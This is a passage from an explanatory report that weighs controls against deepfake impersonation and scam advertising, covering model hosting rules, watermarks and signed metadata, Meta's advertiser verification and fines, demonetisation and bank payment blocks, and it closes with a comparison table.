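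Hosting sites can still make these models harder to get. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, and the researchers found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. Civitai's rules at the time mainly restricted sample images, so a model could stay up if its sample images were not explicit. The sites differ in other ways, and Hugging Face had clearly not enforced its rule fully. The researchers found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of children, which Civitai banned and policed more actively. That suggests enforcement can work, at least on a public site.

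A few uploaders also accounted for many of the models. One user had posted 975 models tagged "Celebrity". Banning the most active accounts would therefore remove many models, though not the copies people had already downloaded.

### What a watermark can prove

A provenance signal is a watermark or signed metadata that records how a file was made. SynthID, Google's watermark, makes small changes to an image or sound that people don't notice but Google's software can detect. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a cryptographically signed statement about the file's origin. If someone alters the file or the statement without creating a new signature, the signature no longer matches.

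These signals show whether a file is AI-made more reliably than a deepfake detector does, because the software doesn't have to guess from flaws in the picture. A valid signal is good evidence that a particular tool made or processed the file, but it doesn't show that the use is forbidden. A creator's own YouTube avatar also carries a SynthID watermark. An interview in which every word is genuine might carry a mark too, if somebody used an AI tool to replace the background.

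A video may lack a watermark or provenance metadata because it is real, because its maker used software that adds neither, or because the maker used an open model with the marking code removed. Metadata can also be lost when someone records the video from a screen or uploads it to a site that strips such data, and heavy editing can damage a watermark.

A simple calculation shows how little a negative result from TikTok's public checker reveals, given that it recognises only files made with ByteDance's own apps, as Kitson notes. Suppose people submit 100 suspicious videos, of which 60 are fake. ByteDance tools made 15 of the fakes, and the marks survive in 12. The checker correctly identifies those 12 and finds nothing in the other 88:

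- Fakes with no detected mark: 60 − 12 = 48
- Genuine videos with no mark: 40
- Chance that an unmarked video is fake: 48 ÷ 88 = 55%

Before the check, each video had a 60% chance of being fake. A negative result lowers that only to 55%, so neither a victim nor a moderator should conclude from it that the video is real.

OpenAI also kept internal tools that searched for matching images and sounds, which it said could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy". Such a search could work even after someone had stripped the metadata, but outsiders could not run it.

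Jarovsky explains that since 2 December 2026, providers of generators on the EU market before August have had to add a machine-readable mark to their output. The marks will help only if platforms read them, and Indicator's 2025 test found correct labels on only about 30% of AI-made posts. Marking is most useful for content from ordinary users who have no reason to remove the mark. It is less useful against scammers, who have a strong incentive to choose a tool that doesn't add one.

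### Checking who buys an advertisement

The fake Jonathan Shaw video reached patients through a paid advertisement, so Meta could have checked the buyer's identity. Advertiser verification requires buyers to prove who they are before an advertisement runs. This makes it harder for a banned buyer to return under a new name, and it works whether the advertisement shows a real doctor, an invented one or no face at all.

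The best evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained and described in articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Taiwan and Singapore require platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements there by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that over a year, investment scams fell by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%.

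These figures differ because they measure different things. Taiwan had also introduced fines, a public reporting portal and its own AI system for scanning advertisements on Meta's platforms. The larger falls reflect the whole programme and come from the government that ran it. Meta's figure is closer to the effect of verification alone.

Another internal analysis helps explain why that effect was modest. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, which means that many verified advertisers also broke the rules. Suppose this was a difference in rates, and that unverified advertisers accounted for 45% of spending, as they did for Meta worldwide in 2024. If all of them had started to behave like verified advertisers, problematic advertising would have fallen by about 31%:

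(0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 − 1) ÷ (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2) = 0.31

The calculation is rough, but the result is close to what Meta measured.

The Taiwanese data also contain rare direct evidence of displacement. Many scammers target several countries with one campaign. When Meta blocked their advertisements in Taiwan, its system showed those advertisements more often in the remaining countries. According to one document, both the revenue and the harm moved there. Taiwan's figures therefore overstate the worldwide benefit of a rule in a single country.

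Scammers can also get verified accounts from other people, so checking an advertising agency is not enough if it rents its account to strangers. A Reuters reporter paid $30 or less for each of several advertising accounts supplied through agencies, some of which Meta listed as trusted partners. His advertisements promised an implausible 10% return a week, and Meta showed them to more than 20,000 people. A consultancy working for Meta found that Chinese advertisers also used AI to make false identity documents.

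Meta (2026) plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It says the other 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. That would be real progress, but because the target measures revenue rather than the number of advertisers, thousands of small scammers could fit within the remaining 10%. The plan's success therefore depends heavily on whether Meta can tell which businesses are low-risk.

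### Why Meta has been slow to verify advertisers

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Spokesperson Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. A Meta executive later said real scams might have accounted for 3–4% of revenue, which The Media Leader calculates as $5 billion to $7 billion.

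Meta's figures suggest that leaving much of the fraud in place was cheaper than stopping it. According to one document, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a brand. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, and estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

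Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for advertisements. This made scams less profitable, and Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly. But if Meta accurately rated 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, it would keep selling advertisements to all of them, including 90 scammers. Pausing their campaigns until they proved who they were would delay the ten honest businesses, which seems acceptable.

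In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Penalties seem to change these decisions. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there. Meta then rushed to comply.

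A small test in Britain and Australia also suggests that fines affect which advertisements Meta blocks. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator counted 1,052 illegal advertisements for risky financial products in one week. Advertisers it had already reported to Meta placed 56% of them. Reuters then submitted a suspicious investment advertisement in both countries. Meta ran it in Britain, where it faced no fine for scam advertisements, and blocked it in Australia, where it could be fined up to A$50 million. One advertisement can't prove that the fines caused the difference, but it shows that Meta had a working check it did not apply in Britain.

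European fines could soon matter more. On 3 December 2026, regulators announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, including AI impersonations of public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue, which is more than its estimated yearly income from high-risk scam advertisements.

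Regulators will need a better way to check whether Meta has improved. In Japan, Meta staff worked out which words and celebrity names people used to search its public advertisement library for scams, then ran the same searches and deleted what they found. Stone said this also removed the advertisements from Meta's platforms, but it made the library look cleaner than the rest of Meta's advertising. Regulators could instead check a random sample of the advertisements people actually saw, which would be much harder for Meta to clean up in advance.

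### Verified accounts and lost income

A verification badge can help viewers tell a doctor's real account from a copy. It doesn't help people who don't look for one, and a thief can take over an account that friends already trust. In October 2024, someone hijacked the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter, added a fake badge with her face on it and promoted a cryptocurrency scheme. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. Meta took the account offline after more than a month. By then, a former colleague had lost C$40,000 and at least four others had lost money.

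Demonetisation stops a channel from earning advertising income but leaves its videos online, so a mistake costs the uploader money without removing speech. YouTube's rule against AI personas that pose as human experts works this way. The rule has less effect on a supplement seller, who earns money from customers and not from YouTube. It also wouldn't have affected the Spanish-language Mearsheimer channels while they were building an audience, because they weren't yet earning anything on YouTube.

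Income mattered little to many people who shared deepfake models. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that users had tipped the makers of Civitai's celebrity models about $1,500 in total, or around four cents per model, so ending those tips would have discouraged few of them.

Civitai itself depended more on payments. In May 2025, it banned models and images of real people, saying that prospective payment partners required the ban. A payment company can force a change across a whole site without examining each file. This power could also harm lawful speech, because it lets the company refuse to serve a site that hosts legal satire or adult material, and the people affected may have no right of appeal.

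### Stopping the payment

Banks can stop a scam after every other control has failed. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, warn the customer or block an account that several victims have paid, all without knowing whether a voice was cloned. A card company can stop serving a seller that sets up debits without permission, as the sellers of Glyco Balance did to Janis in Adelaide.

Banks and platforms each see part of the fraud, since Meta knows which advertisement someone clicked and the bank knows where the money went. The European Commission wants Meta to share warning signs of suspected scams with trusted outsiders, including banks. If a bank reported that ten customers had lost money after clicking the same advertisement, Meta could remove it without first establishing whose face it showed.

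Scammers can avoid some of these checks by asking for cash or cryptocurrency, or by moving money quickly through other people's accounts. Sharon Brightwell, for example, paid in cash. A bank clerk might have questioned the withdrawal, but no software could have recalled the money. In the Canadian case, police traced C$65,000 to Nigeria but could not recover it.

It is hard to measure how many impersonation scams banks prevent. A bank that stops a transfer may never learn what persuaded the customer to make it, so its fraud figures are unlikely to distinguish scams that used deepfakes from those that didn't.

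### How the controls compare

The table includes likeness detection for comparison. "Victim" means the person whose face or voice the fake uses, who is often not the person who loses money.

| Control | What it can reach | What the victim has to do | Risk to lawful speech | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness detection | Fakes of enrolled people on platforms that scan | Enrol, review matches and request removal | Moderate, because a claim can block satire or genuine footage | No published miss rate or removal times |
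| Consent checks and refusals | Fakes made with a generator that applies them | Often nothing, though some people had to complain first | Moderate, because a generator may refuse satire | Company descriptions and known failures |
| EU nudification ban | Tools that make fake sexual images | Nothing | Low | None yet |
| Watermarks and signed metadata | Fakes from tools that add marks, if the marks survive | Sometimes check and report a file | Low if platforms only add labels | Audits of labels, but little on harm |
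| Advertiser verification | Paid scams, including those with invented people | Nothing | Low for product advertisements, higher for anonymous political ones | Meta's internal tests and Taiwan's figures |
| Demonetisation | Channels that live on advertising income | Usually nothing, unless the platform misses the channel | Low, because the video stays up | No measured effect |
| Bank and payment blocks | Scams on any platform and by phone | Nothing | Low for fraud, high if payment companies restrict legal material | Little that separates impersonation from other fraud |

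Controls on advertisers and payments help protect people whom likeness detection leaves out, such as doctors who never enrolled and parents who get a fake call. They are much less useful against political fakes that people post for free, because there may be no advertiser to verify and no payment to stop. To limit those fakes, a platform has to judge the video itself, which is where it is most likely to remove satire by mistake.
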